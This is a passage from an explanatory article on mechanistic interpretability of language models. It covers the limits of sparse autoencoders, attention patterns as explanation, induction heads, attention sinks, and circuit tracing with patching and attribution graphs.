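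The penalty can also merge concepts that people would keep apart, as it did with the French recipe. Grindrod gives the example of a small dictionary with features for circle, square, red, blue and green, where a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can instead have one feature for each of the six combinations of colour and shape. Only one feature then has to fire for a blue square, but the dictionary has no feature for blue alone. Matryoshka autoencoders train part of the dictionary to reconstruct activations without the rest. This pushes that part towards general features and reduces both absorption and merging.

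Two dictionaries can also differ just because they started from different random numbers. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features on the same MLP of Llama 3 8B and found that they shared only about 30% of their features. Bricken and colleagues had reported a more encouraging result for a few examples. The activations of their Arabic feature had a correlation of 0.91 with those of a feature from a second transformer, trained from a different random start. Both results could be right if common and distinctive concepts, such as Arabic script, recur in every run while rarer ones do not.

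Tests with artificial data are useful because researchers know which features the dictionary should find. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, describes a test with 128 true features. A dictionary that kept the 20 largest activations recovered 98.4% of the features, but one that kept the 50 largest recovered only 23.4%. For a real language model, nobody knows the right number to keep.

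### Do dictionaries help with practical tasks?

A dictionary with these faults could still be useful, so researchers have compared dictionaries with simpler methods on practical tasks. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. Detectors built from dictionary features did worse than ordinary linear probes, which also needed much less computation. The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

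Results for classifying text depend heavily on the baseline the dictionary is compared with. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe favourable results from studies whose baseline used only the activation at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues added a baseline that combined the activations from all tokens, the dictionary's apparent advantage shrank.

*AxBench* (Wu et al., January 2025) tests how well a steering method can make a model include a given concept, such as baseball, in its answers to ordinary instructions. Another model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the whole score 0. Simple baselines beat sparse autoencoders, and telling the model in the prompt to include the concept worked best.

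Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that the benchmark used badly chosen features. AxBench relied on labels written by a language model. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the tags users had put on Stack Exchange posts, and kept features that had a strong effect on the output. They also tuned the steering strength for each feature, where AxBench had used one strength for all. Steering with these features worked almost as well as LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the model's weights, but not as well as prompting.

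The reply shows that poor labels caused much of the earlier failure. However, it makes the dictionary depend on human labels, and part of the dictionary's appeal was that it didn't need them. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so their result applies to concepts for which the dictionary has a good feature. A user who wants to steer towards another concept may not find a suitable feature.

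Other comparisons also favour simpler methods. In a test of how well methods controlled the language of a model's answers, a direction computed from differences between average activations scored 84.5, while one based on dictionary features scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the two methods used different layers, so the dictionary may not explain the whole gap. The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the method. Editing dictionary features improved a sentiment classifier's score by 37 points with one prompt template and by 3 with another.

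All these tasks begin with a known concept, where a dictionary has the least to offer because anyone who can collect examples of the concept can train a probe. The survey therefore recommends starting with probes or simple directions when the target is known, and using a dictionary to discover concepts nobody thought to look for or when many questions can share one dictionary. The benchmarks probably understate the value of discovery because it is harder to score than detection, but they offer little evidence of how large that value is.

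### The cost of a dictionary for every layer

A dictionary covers only one point in a model. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, a public set of dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models, has separate dictionaries for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of each layer. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, needs 78 dictionaries, one for each of these points. According to DeepMind, the main 2024 release took about 15% as much compute as training the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and required storing about 20 million gigabytes of activations.

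The compute needed to train dictionaries depends heavily on their size. Llama-3.1-8B has a width of 4,096, so a dictionary of 131,072 features has about 1.07 billion encoder and decoder weights. Three dictionaries for each of its 32 layers would have 103 billion weights, 13 times as many as the model. Training them on 8 billion tokens at 6 operations per weight per token would take about 5 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.7% of the compute used to train the model. If each dictionary had 16 million features and trained on 40 billion tokens, as the GPT-4 dictionary did, the full set would take about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the model's training compute. Software that skips inactive features can avoid some of this arithmetic. Gao and colleagues also found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

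Then someone has to label the features and check the labels. Bricken and colleagues estimated in 2023 that using a large language model to simulate 100,000 features on one 4,096-token text would cost between $12,500 and $25,000.

### Splitting the weights instead

Parameter decomposition splits the model's weights instead of its activations. It tries to write the weights as a sum of simple components, only a few of which matter for any one input. A small matrix shows the idea:

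[3 1; 1 3] = [2 2; 2 2] + [1 −1; −1 1]

where a semicolon separates the rows. For the input (1, 1), the second component gives (0, 0), so one can delete it without changing the output, (4, 4). For (1, −1), the first component gives (0, 0) and the second does all the work. Splitting the same matrix into its two columns, [3 0; 1 0] + [0 1; 0 3], would also add up correctly, but both of those components would be needed for both inputs. The method looks for the first kind of split.

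Dan Braun and colleagues introduced a version of this in January 2025. Their training procedure requires the components to add up to the original weights, to be simple, and to reproduce the model's output when only the important ones are active. In toy networks with a known answer, the procedure recovered features in superposition and found mechanisms spread over two layers. A second version from the same year used the simplest possible components, like the four in the example, and was easier to train.

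This method is appealing because its components are parts of the model's own weights. An autoencoder can find a pattern from the text that appears in the activations but that the model doesn't use, whereas a component of the weights counts as important only if removing it changes the output. But the split still depends on how the researcher balances accuracy against simplicity, so the researcher must still choose between one concept and two. It is also unclear whether the method, which has worked on toy networks, can handle billions of weights.

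### Are features the parts of meaning?

Dictionaries have also come up in a philosophical dispute about whether a representation can have meaning by itself. Holists think it has meaning only through its relations to the rest of the system. Language models seem to fit this view, because rotating the vector space changes the words' vectors but leaves "queen" and "prince" just as close to "king". Grindrod and two colleagues had argued that a word's meaning in a model is its place in a network of similar words, so two models represent a word in the same way if it has the same neighbours in both.

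A word might get its meaning from the features it is made of rather than from its neighbours. "King", for example, might be a sum of "masculine", "royal" and "leader". In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the model might subtract "ferocious" from "lion" and add "cuddly". Holism could still be true if every word were related to every feature, but most people who believe in such features think that a word has only a few.

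One argument for this picture is that a dictionary rebuilds an activation by adding features together, so the features must be its parts. Grindrod objects by comparing this to printing every English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten strips. Many words could be rebuilt from strips of other words, but that wouldn't make a strip part of a word's meaning. The evidence that features are parts of meaning therefore has to come from what they respond to.

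He looked at the features for "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. The strongest was for forms of the word "grow". Others were for the ending "-ing", for words that precede "me" or "myself", and for verbs about the body. The feature for "grow" supplies most of the meaning, so the dictionary has hardly broken the word into anything simpler. A random sample of features from Gemma 2 2B included ones for air conditioning systems and video compression standards, which are unlikely to be parts of other meanings. Splitting and merging make the features in larger dictionaries even more specialised.

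An older objection from the philosopher Jerry Fodor also applies to the idea of adding up parts. If "red" is "coloured" plus something else, that something else should be a possible meaning by itself, but it is hard to see how anything could have it without being coloured. Features make the puzzle worse because they come in degrees, and it isn't clear what half the usual amount of "royal" would mean.

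Grindrod concludes that features belong beside words in the network of meanings, not underneath them. This saves his holism only if the features can be counted. Infinitely many directions lie between any two features, and a network with a node for each direction would be hard to define. He replies that nothing meaningful lies halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning systems". That is convincing for this pair, but less so for features that lie on a curve. Olah suggests that a model might place "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's count of the characters in a line does vary almost continuously. Grindrod allows that some meanings, such as that of "tall", may be continuous, in which case at least part of his network would need something other than separate nodes.

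The Arabic feature that recurred in a second model is harder to count as evidence for either view. Bricken and colleagues take such matches as a sign that features exist to some extent beyond individual models, which seems to favour units with meanings of their own. But both models learned from the same text, so a holist would expect the feature to have the same relations in each. The direction itself doesn't account for the shared meaning, because separately trained models need not share coordinates.

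## What do attention patterns reveal?

An attention pattern is the full set of weights that a head computes for a text. It shows which positions the head draws on, but not what the head copies from them, whether later layers use what was copied, or why those positions scored highest. The pattern looks like the most readable part of a transformer because its weights refer to tokens rather than to directions that someone first has to find and label.

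### What the weights leave out

In the worked example earlier, the head at "of" gave "capital" a weight of 0.25 and "of" a weight of 0.50. Multiplying each weight by its value vector gives (0, 2) for "capital" and (1, 1) for "of", so "capital" contributes the longer vector despite having half the weight. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) therefore plots attention patterns with each weight scaled by the length of the value vector.

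The scaled pattern still doesn't show what the contribution means or whether it affects the prediction. If no later component uses the second entry, the contribution from "capital" has no effect.

Attention patterns also become harder to interpret in deeper layers. Suppose a first-layer head copies information about "France" to the position of "is", and a second-layer head at a later token attends to "is". The second head's pattern points to "is", but the useful information came from "France". After dozens of layers, the attention weight on a token applies to everything its position has accumulated.

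### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about this in 2019, mostly using recurrent networks with a single attention layer. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained such networks on tasks including judging film reviews and recognising diabetes in hospital records. They first ranked the words in each text by attention weight, then by how strongly the prediction responded to each word when the weights stayed fixed. On long film reviews, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.37, meaning they agreed on the order of about 68% of word pairs, compared with 50% by chance. With a simpler network that processed each word separately before the attention layer, they agreed on about 83%. Jain and Wallace suspected that agreement was lower for the recurrent network because each of its vectors already contained information from the surrounding words,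 which is also true of the vectors in a transformer's deeper layers.

"Attention Is Not Explanation" also changed the attention weights while leaving the rest of the network alone. For one negative review, the original pattern highlighted "waste", but a very different pattern that highlighted "was" gave the same prediction, a 1% probability that the review was positive. Such alternatives often existed across the datasets, and shuffling the weights at random often changed the predictions little. The main exception was records that the network classed as showing diabetes, probably because a few words there were decisive.

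Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the network would never have produced these alternative weights, because Jain and Wallace had searched for them separately for each text. They also thought that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false. They ran four tests of their own:

- They replaced the weights with a plain average. On two news datasets this hardly affected accuracy, so shuffling the weights there couldn't show much about attention.
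- They retrained the network from different random starts. For records without diabetes, the patterns varied widely anyway, which makes the alternative patterns less surprising.
- They gave the learned weights to a simple model that processed each word without its context, to see if the weights would help it.
- They trained a complete second network to match the first one's predictions with different attention weights.

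The second network succeeded, so a trained model can reach nearly the same predictions with a different pattern. But its weights were usually much less useful to the simple model, as these F1 scores show (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1):

| Source of the simple model's weights | Film reviews | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.888 | 0.699 |
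| Original network | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| Second network | 0.700 | 0.503 |

On records of anaemia, the second network's weights worked as well as the original's. In the other cases, the original weights evidently contained information about which words matter. However, Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that their results should caution anyone who wants attention to give the one true explanation of a prediction, so the two papers are closer than their titles suggest. An attention pattern is a reasonable source of hypotheses about which words a model relied on, but poor proof of them. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that anyone who only wants to rank input words by importance should use methods designed for that, such as measuring how the output responds to each word.

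### The QK and OV circuits

Interpretability researchers have since asked a different question: what algorithm does a head carry out? Elhage and colleagues approached it by splitting each head into two parts. Leaving out scaling and normalisation, the score of position j for a head at position i, and the head's output there, are

score = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, output = sum over j of aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the residual stream vectors, and aᵢⱼ is the attention weight. W_QK combines the query and key matrices and determines where the head attends. W_OV combines the value and output matrices and determines what the head adds to the stream from the positions it attends to. The attention pattern depends only on W_QK, so two heads with identical patterns can copy different information.

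In a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, researchers can describe each attention head with two tables. One gives the score between any current token and any earlier token, and the other gives the effect of attending to an earlier token on the logit of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared knowing these tables to having a large database, because the algorithm is no longer mysterious but nobody can keep it all in mind.

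The tables also explain some odd mistakes. Suppose a head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and raises the logits of "mind" and "bay". This helps the model predict "keep it in mind" and "keep it at bay". But the head's output depends only on what it attends to, so it also makes "keep it in bay" and "keep it at mind" more likely. Using two heads could avoid this, but a small model has few heads.

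These tables can be hard to reproduce. In 2024 notes, Anthropic reported that about 25–75% of the entries it examined were interpretable in its best runs, on models with one to four layers, and that the results were sensitive to training details.

### How an induction head works

With two attention layers, heads can work together. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues a repeated sequence by predicting B after A B … A. For example, if each word is one token, it predicts "Dursley" after "Mrs Dursley met Mrs".

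In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity into an unused part of the stream. Each position then holds two pieces of information:

| Position | Its own token | Copied from the position before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mrs | nothing |
| 2 | Dursley | Mrs |
| 3 | met | Dursley |
| 4 | Mrs | met |

The induction head in the second layer computes its query from a position's own token but its keys from the copied tokens. At position 4 the query represents "Mrs", and only the key at position 2 matches. If the match scores 8 and the other positions score 0, position 2 gets a weight of about 0.999. The OV part of the head then copies position 2's own token, "Dursley", and raises its logit. Raising the logit by 3 would multiply the odds of "Dursley" by about 20.

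A standard one-layer model can't do this. Its key at "Dursley" contains nothing about the preceding word, so the head can't find the match. The head could attend to the first "Mrs", but then it could only copy information about "Mrs".

The induction head's pattern is informative because it points to the word the model is about to predict. But the head attends to that word because of the word before it, which the pattern doesn't show. The previous-token head's pattern is even less helpful by itself, since it only shows every token attending to the one before it.

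Elhage and colleagues tested this account on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still found the matches, so they must apply a general rule rather than rely on which words usually go together. A later correction to the paper added that two of the heads also used information from a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

### Learning from the prompt

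Induction heads may help explain in-context learning, a model's ability to use its prompt to improve its predictions without changing its weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training and measured this ability as the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4, and induction heads appeared in the same period. One-layer models showed little of either change.

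The models' predictions changed as the theory implies. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, they got better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Two changes that arise together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also altered the architecture. They let each head mix a token's key with the key of the token before it, which makes a separate previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. They did not run such a test on their largest models, where they described their evidence as correlational.

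Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that the answer depends on what one measures. They gave 12 models, with up to 7 billion parameters, ten worked examples of a task followed by a new question. They compared induction heads with "function vector" heads, whose output represents the task. To find the function vector heads, they averaged each head's output over normal prompts and inserted it into prompts with shuffled answers. If the correct answer became more likely, the head had supplied information about the task.

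Removing the function vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. Removing induction heads also reduced it somewhat, but in models with over a billion parameters, doing so was no more harmful than removing random heads when Yin and Steinhardt left the best function vector heads in place. On the measure Olsson and colleagues used, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in all but the smaller models, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Induction heads therefore seem to help a model continue long texts more than they help it learn a task from examples.

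Induction heads can be essential for continuing a repeated sequence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences. Removing the induction heads reduced the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance and made one with 3 billion do much worse. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

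Many function vector heads began as induction heads and changed during training, but Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the opposite direction. They speculate that the simpler induction mechanism makes the more complex function vector mechanism easier to learn.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studies how induction heads form, using a minimal task and a modified transformer. Only three dimensions of the space of possible weights accounted for the emergence of an induction head. The training time needed for one to form grew with the square of the context length, so doubling the context roughly quadrupled the time.

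### Attention sinks

When an induction head finds no match, it usually attends to the first token. Many heads in ordinary transformers do something similar, so the first token often gets most of the weight even if it means little. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

According to the usual explanation, sinks let a head add almost nothing to the stream even though its softmax weights must add up to 1. If 1,000 tokens are available, none is relevant and all score 0, the head adds the average of their value vectors, which is mostly noise. If the first token scores 12 instead, it gets 99.4% of the weight, and the head adds almost nothing when that token's value vector is close to zero. A relevant token with a score of 20 would still take more than 99.9% of the weight. The first token is a convenient sink because every later position can attend to it.

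A large weight on the sink therefore usually means that the head is inactive. The sink still matters, because without it the head would have to spread that weight over the other tokens.

Sinks tend to occur alongside massive activations, a few entries of the residual stream that are far larger than the rest. In 2024, Mingjie Sun and colleagues reported activations that were 100,000 times larger than typical entries and barely changed from one text to another. These could produce a sink through normalisation. RMSNorm turns (1000, 1, −2, 3) into about (2, 0.002, −0.004, 0.006), which leaves almost nothing except the large entry. The key and value are then nearly constant whatever the token is, and training can set the weights so that the key scores highly and the value is close to zero.

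A head that could turn off its output would not need an attention sink. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) tested a gate that scales a head's output, like the one in Kimi K3. Both ordinary and mixture-of-experts models trained with this gate on 3.5 trillion tokens showed no attention sink. The learned constant in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's softmax also gives heads an alternative to a sink, because it works like an extra token with a value of zero.

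Gates remove one source of misleading patterns but add another. A head may give "France" a weight of 0.9 and then multiply the result by 0.01, but the pattern would show only the 0.9. A gate with a separate number for each entry also blurs the split between QK and OV, because what the head copies then also depends on the current token. For example, a head that attends to "keep" could make "mind" more likely when the current token is "in", and "bay" more likely when it is "at".

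### Heads that share work

Even a correct description of one head may cover only part of what it does. The head that attends to "keep" helps with several phrases, and each head in the first layer of a small model may contain many such rules. In five of their 12 models, Yin and Steinhardt found heads that ranked in the top 2% both as induction heads and as function vector heads. These made up only 5–15% of the top induction heads, but the overlap explained most of the harm from removing induction heads in the larger models.

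Several heads can also share one job. If two heads each add 1 to the logit of "mind", removing either leaves half the effect, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the removed head was unimportant. More broadly, jobs may be spread over heads much as features may be spread over neurons. Anthropic calls this possibility attention superposition, and its 2024 notes treat it as a problem still to be studied.

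Heads in different layers can combine too. If one head moves information from the subject of a clause to its verb, and a head in a later layer attends to the previous verb, the pair retrieves the subject of the previous clause, which neither head's attention pattern shows on its own. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so there are about 508,000 pairs of heads from different layers. Elhage and colleagues found that such pairs contributed little in the two-layer model they studied, but expected the pairs to matter more in larger models.

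### Why a head attends to one token and not another

The QK formula offers a way to explain a pattern. The residual stream at each position is a sum of contributions, so a score is a sum over pairs, with one contribution from the current position and one from the earlier position. For the induction head at the second "Mrs", the score for "Dursley" might break down like this:

| At the current position | "The previous token was Mrs" | "This is a surname" |
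|---|---|---|
| "This token is Mrs" | 6 | 1.5 |
| "This is a story" | 0 | 0.5 |

"Dursley" gets a total score of 8. Another surname without "Mrs" before it would score 2. The match on "Mrs" accounts for the whole difference, and gives "Dursley" about 400 times as much weight as the other surname. An explanation has to compare candidates' scores, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax weights.

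In 2025, Anthropic researchers applied this approach to dictionary features, which let them list the pairs of features that contributed most to a head's score. The list can be long, since 100 active features at each of two positions form 10,000 pairs. It also omits whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

Matching the previous token also isn't always enough. As *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* points out, a token such as "San" or "New" can have several successors in the same text. If "San Francisco" and "San Diego" have both appeared, the simple induction rule gives both cities the same score, and only other information about the context can favour one.

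## Can a whole computation be traced from input to output?

For some short prompts, researchers can trace a simplified version of the computation from the input tokens to the predicted token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reported that Anthropic's method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Even in those cases, the method captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

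Such a trace is called a circuit, which is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable part of a computation. A simple example is a previous-token head and the induction head that uses its output. Researchers look for larger circuits by changing one component at a time and measuring the effect on the output.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation switches a component off, most simply by setting its output to zero. But zero may be a very unusual value for that output. If one entry of a head's output is always between 9 and 11, later layers may rely on it being around 10, and a zero would disrupt them regardless of what information the head carries. Researchers therefore often replace the output with its average over many texts, which removes only the part that varies.

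Activation patching runs the model on two prompts and copies an activation from one run into the other. Suppose the prompts are "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and we measure the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome":

| Run | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| France prompt | 4 |
| Italy prompt | −3 |
| Italy prompt, with one head's output at "is" copied from the France run | 1.2 |

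The patch raises the difference by 4.2, which is 60% of the gap of 7 between the two runs. The model now favours "Paris" by about 3 to 1 on a prompt about Italy, so this head evidently carries much of the information about which country the prompt mentions. If patching another head raised the difference only to −2.9, that head would account for about 1% of the gap.

Patching can reveal only components that behave differently on the two prompts. If both prompts ask for a capital city, a head that causes later layers to produce a capital would do the same thing in both runs. Patching it would change nothing, although ablating it might make the answer wrong. A researcher could find that head by comparing "The capital of France is" with "The language of France is".

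### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used these methods on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. They gave it unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of 100,000 examples. On average, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher than the other name's, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

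They started at the output and worked backwards with path patching. This version of patching changes what a head sends to one chosen later component and leaves its direct effect on other components alone. The replacement activations came from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | What its heads do in the example |
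|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | Send a similar signal, using what the previous-token heads copied |
| S-inhibition heads | Bring the signal to the last position and steer the name movers away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
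| Name movers | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Do the name movers' job if those are switched off |

The signal that the name is repeated mainly encodes the position of the first "John". When Wang and colleagues patched in signals from sentences with the names in other positions, the logit difference fell almost as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Signals from sentences with a different name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. The induction heads therefore serve a different function here from their usual one of continuing a repeated sequence, and someone who knew only the usual function would have misread this circuit.

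Wang and colleagues tested whether the circuit was sufficient by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average. The logit difference was still 87% of the full model's. They also tested whether the circuit was complete, meaning that it contains everything the model uses for the task. If it is, removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model should leave the two performing about equally well. This held when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But a search for the worst case found sets whose removal produced a gap between them of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. The circuit's 26 heads form about 67 million possible sets, so the researchers could check only a small sample.

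The circuit also leaves out part of the computation. It covers only attention heads, yet the model failed the task when Wang and colleagues removed all the MLPs after the first layer. It explains why the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", but the right name received only 49% on average, which means much of the remaining probability went to words the study didn't examine.

Knowing the circuit did help the researchers find a weakness. Since the model detects which name is repeated, they repeated both names by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part where John gives her something. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% without the added sentence. The researchers acknowledged that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

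### Attribution graphs

An attention head can do many unrelated jobs, so a circuit made of whole heads is a coarse description. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds circuits from learned features instead. Its attribution graphs show which features contributed to one predicted token on one prompt, and how strongly each influenced the others.

The researchers first build a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder replaces the MLPs. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the graphs. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, while the cross-layer transcoder placed them all in the first layer. The largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million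 features, of which about 235 were active per token.

The replacement for a smaller 18-layer model predicted the same token as the original on only half of the test prompts, so the researchers add error terms. If an MLP outputs (5, 2) and the features reconstruct (4, 2), the graph includes an error node that supplies the missing (1, 0). The corrected model then matches the original exactly on that prompt, but the graph doesn't show where the (1, 0) came from.

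They also freeze the attention patterns, so each head keeps its weights from the original run, and the divisors used in normalisation. The total input to a feature is then a simple sum. Suppose a "Texas" feature receives 2 from a "Dallas" feature, 0.5 from a "state" feature and 0.5 from an error node. Its input is 3, and "Dallas" accounts for two-thirds of it. Without the freezing, a stronger "Dallas" feature could also change where the heads attend, and the input would no longer be a simple sum.

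Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so software prunes those with little influence on the output. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain. Researchers then group similar features by hand. They test the simplified graph by changing features in the original model, because the replacement model can give the right output by a different mechanism.

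### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may first work out that the state is Texas, or it may have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph that Lindsey and colleagues obtained shows both an indirect path from "Dallas" to "Austin" and a more direct one that works alongside it. In the indirect path, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate features that make the model likely to name a capital. The "Texas" features and the capital-naming features together favour "Austin".

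The researchers then suppressed groups of features by pushing their activations below zero. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

In the strongest test, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer. But the swap doesn't measure how much the direct path normally contributes, so it doesn't show that the model answers only by two-step reasoning.

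### Adding 36 and 59

The graph for "calc: 36+59=" shows paths that work at different levels of precision. One estimates the size of the sum and activates a feature for "about 92". Another uses only the last digits. When one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, a feature fires and activates another feature for sums ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

The feature for a 6 and a 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. The model needs such entries partly because a feature's input is the sum of a contribution from each number. The input for 1 + 4 plus the input for 2 + 3 must therefore equal the input for 1 + 3 plus the input for 2 + 4. If a feature with a threshold of zero fires on the first two sums, it must also fire on at least one of the other two, neither of which makes 5. Detecting "the sum is 5" therefore takes at least one intermediate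 step, such as recognising particular pairs of digits.

Ameisen and colleagues confirmed that the paths are largely separate. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the estimate of about 92 barely changed, but the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 and kept the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a 9 should give 92, because 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. So the graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change, but not always what it would change to.

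Lindsey and colleagues found that the table entry was also active outside arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995, apparently by adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When they replaced it with the entry for two 9s, the prediction became 1998. This is good evidence that the model reuses a general component, which a graph of a single prompt could not show.

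### Improvements since March 2025

Freezing the attention patterns left a large part of the computation unexplained. For example, when asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B". The original graph showed only that the model copied "B" from the list of options, not how it chose that option.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) addressed this by extending the graphs to show which feature pairs contribute to each head's attention scores. The heads that copied "B" were attending to features for "correct answer". When the researchers weakened these features at option B and strengthened them at another option, the model's answer changed. The method doesn't yet automatically identify what keeps a head from attending elsewhere.

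Information can travel between distant layers through attention heads by too many routes to list, so Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders at every layer and traced connections only between neighbouring layers. This kept the number of routes manageable, but the MLPs' effects no longer add up as simply as they do with transcoders.

Other researchers can now check this work. Anthropic's *open source circuit tracing* announced a free software library, and Neuronpedia has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. The choice of features is also unsettled again. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features gave better graphs than neurons, but if Arora and colleagues are right about how sparse neuron descriptions are, researchers might be able to trace circuits without first training transcoders.

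### Why labels aren't enough

Parallel paths make an explanation long, even when every part is correctly labeled. Adding two small numbers already involves several paths. A simple task can also be spread over many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Someone who had labeled every feature would still have to work out which ones contribute on each prompt.

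Networks can also compensate for a missing part, which can make ablation misleading. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of "Mary", and removing it causes a backup head to add 2.8. The ablation would show an effect of only 0.2, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the head matters little.

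Wang and colleagues suspected this self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that other attention layers compensated for an ablated one even in models trained without dropout. Kamath and colleagues suspect the same effect in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To stop the model from repeating a name, they had to alter 3 to 10% of its heads, but fewer than half as many when they kept the other heads' attention patterns fixed.

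Layers can counteract each other even in an intact model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven families of open-weight models, many layers partly reverse what the previous layer added to the residual stream. The cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions averaged about −0.2. For two contributions of equal length, this means the second cancels a fifth of the first. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 31 pairs of neighbouring layers, a line break triggered about 12 such corrections and the word "sustainability" about 8.

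Patrawala and colleagues propose that layers add candidate features and later layers remove the unsuitable ones. Whatever the reason for the reversals, they make tracing harder, because a feature accurately labeled at one layer may contribute little to the answer if the next layer cancels it.

The number of possible paths grows quickly with the size of the model. At each layer, information can pass through one of the heads or skip them all. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so there are 13¹², or about 23 trillion, routes through its attention layers. Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers of 32 heads, has 33³², or about 4 × 10⁴⁸, before counting its MLPs or the choice of positions. Most routes probably matter very little, and pruning relies on this. But software still has to find the important ones without checking them all.

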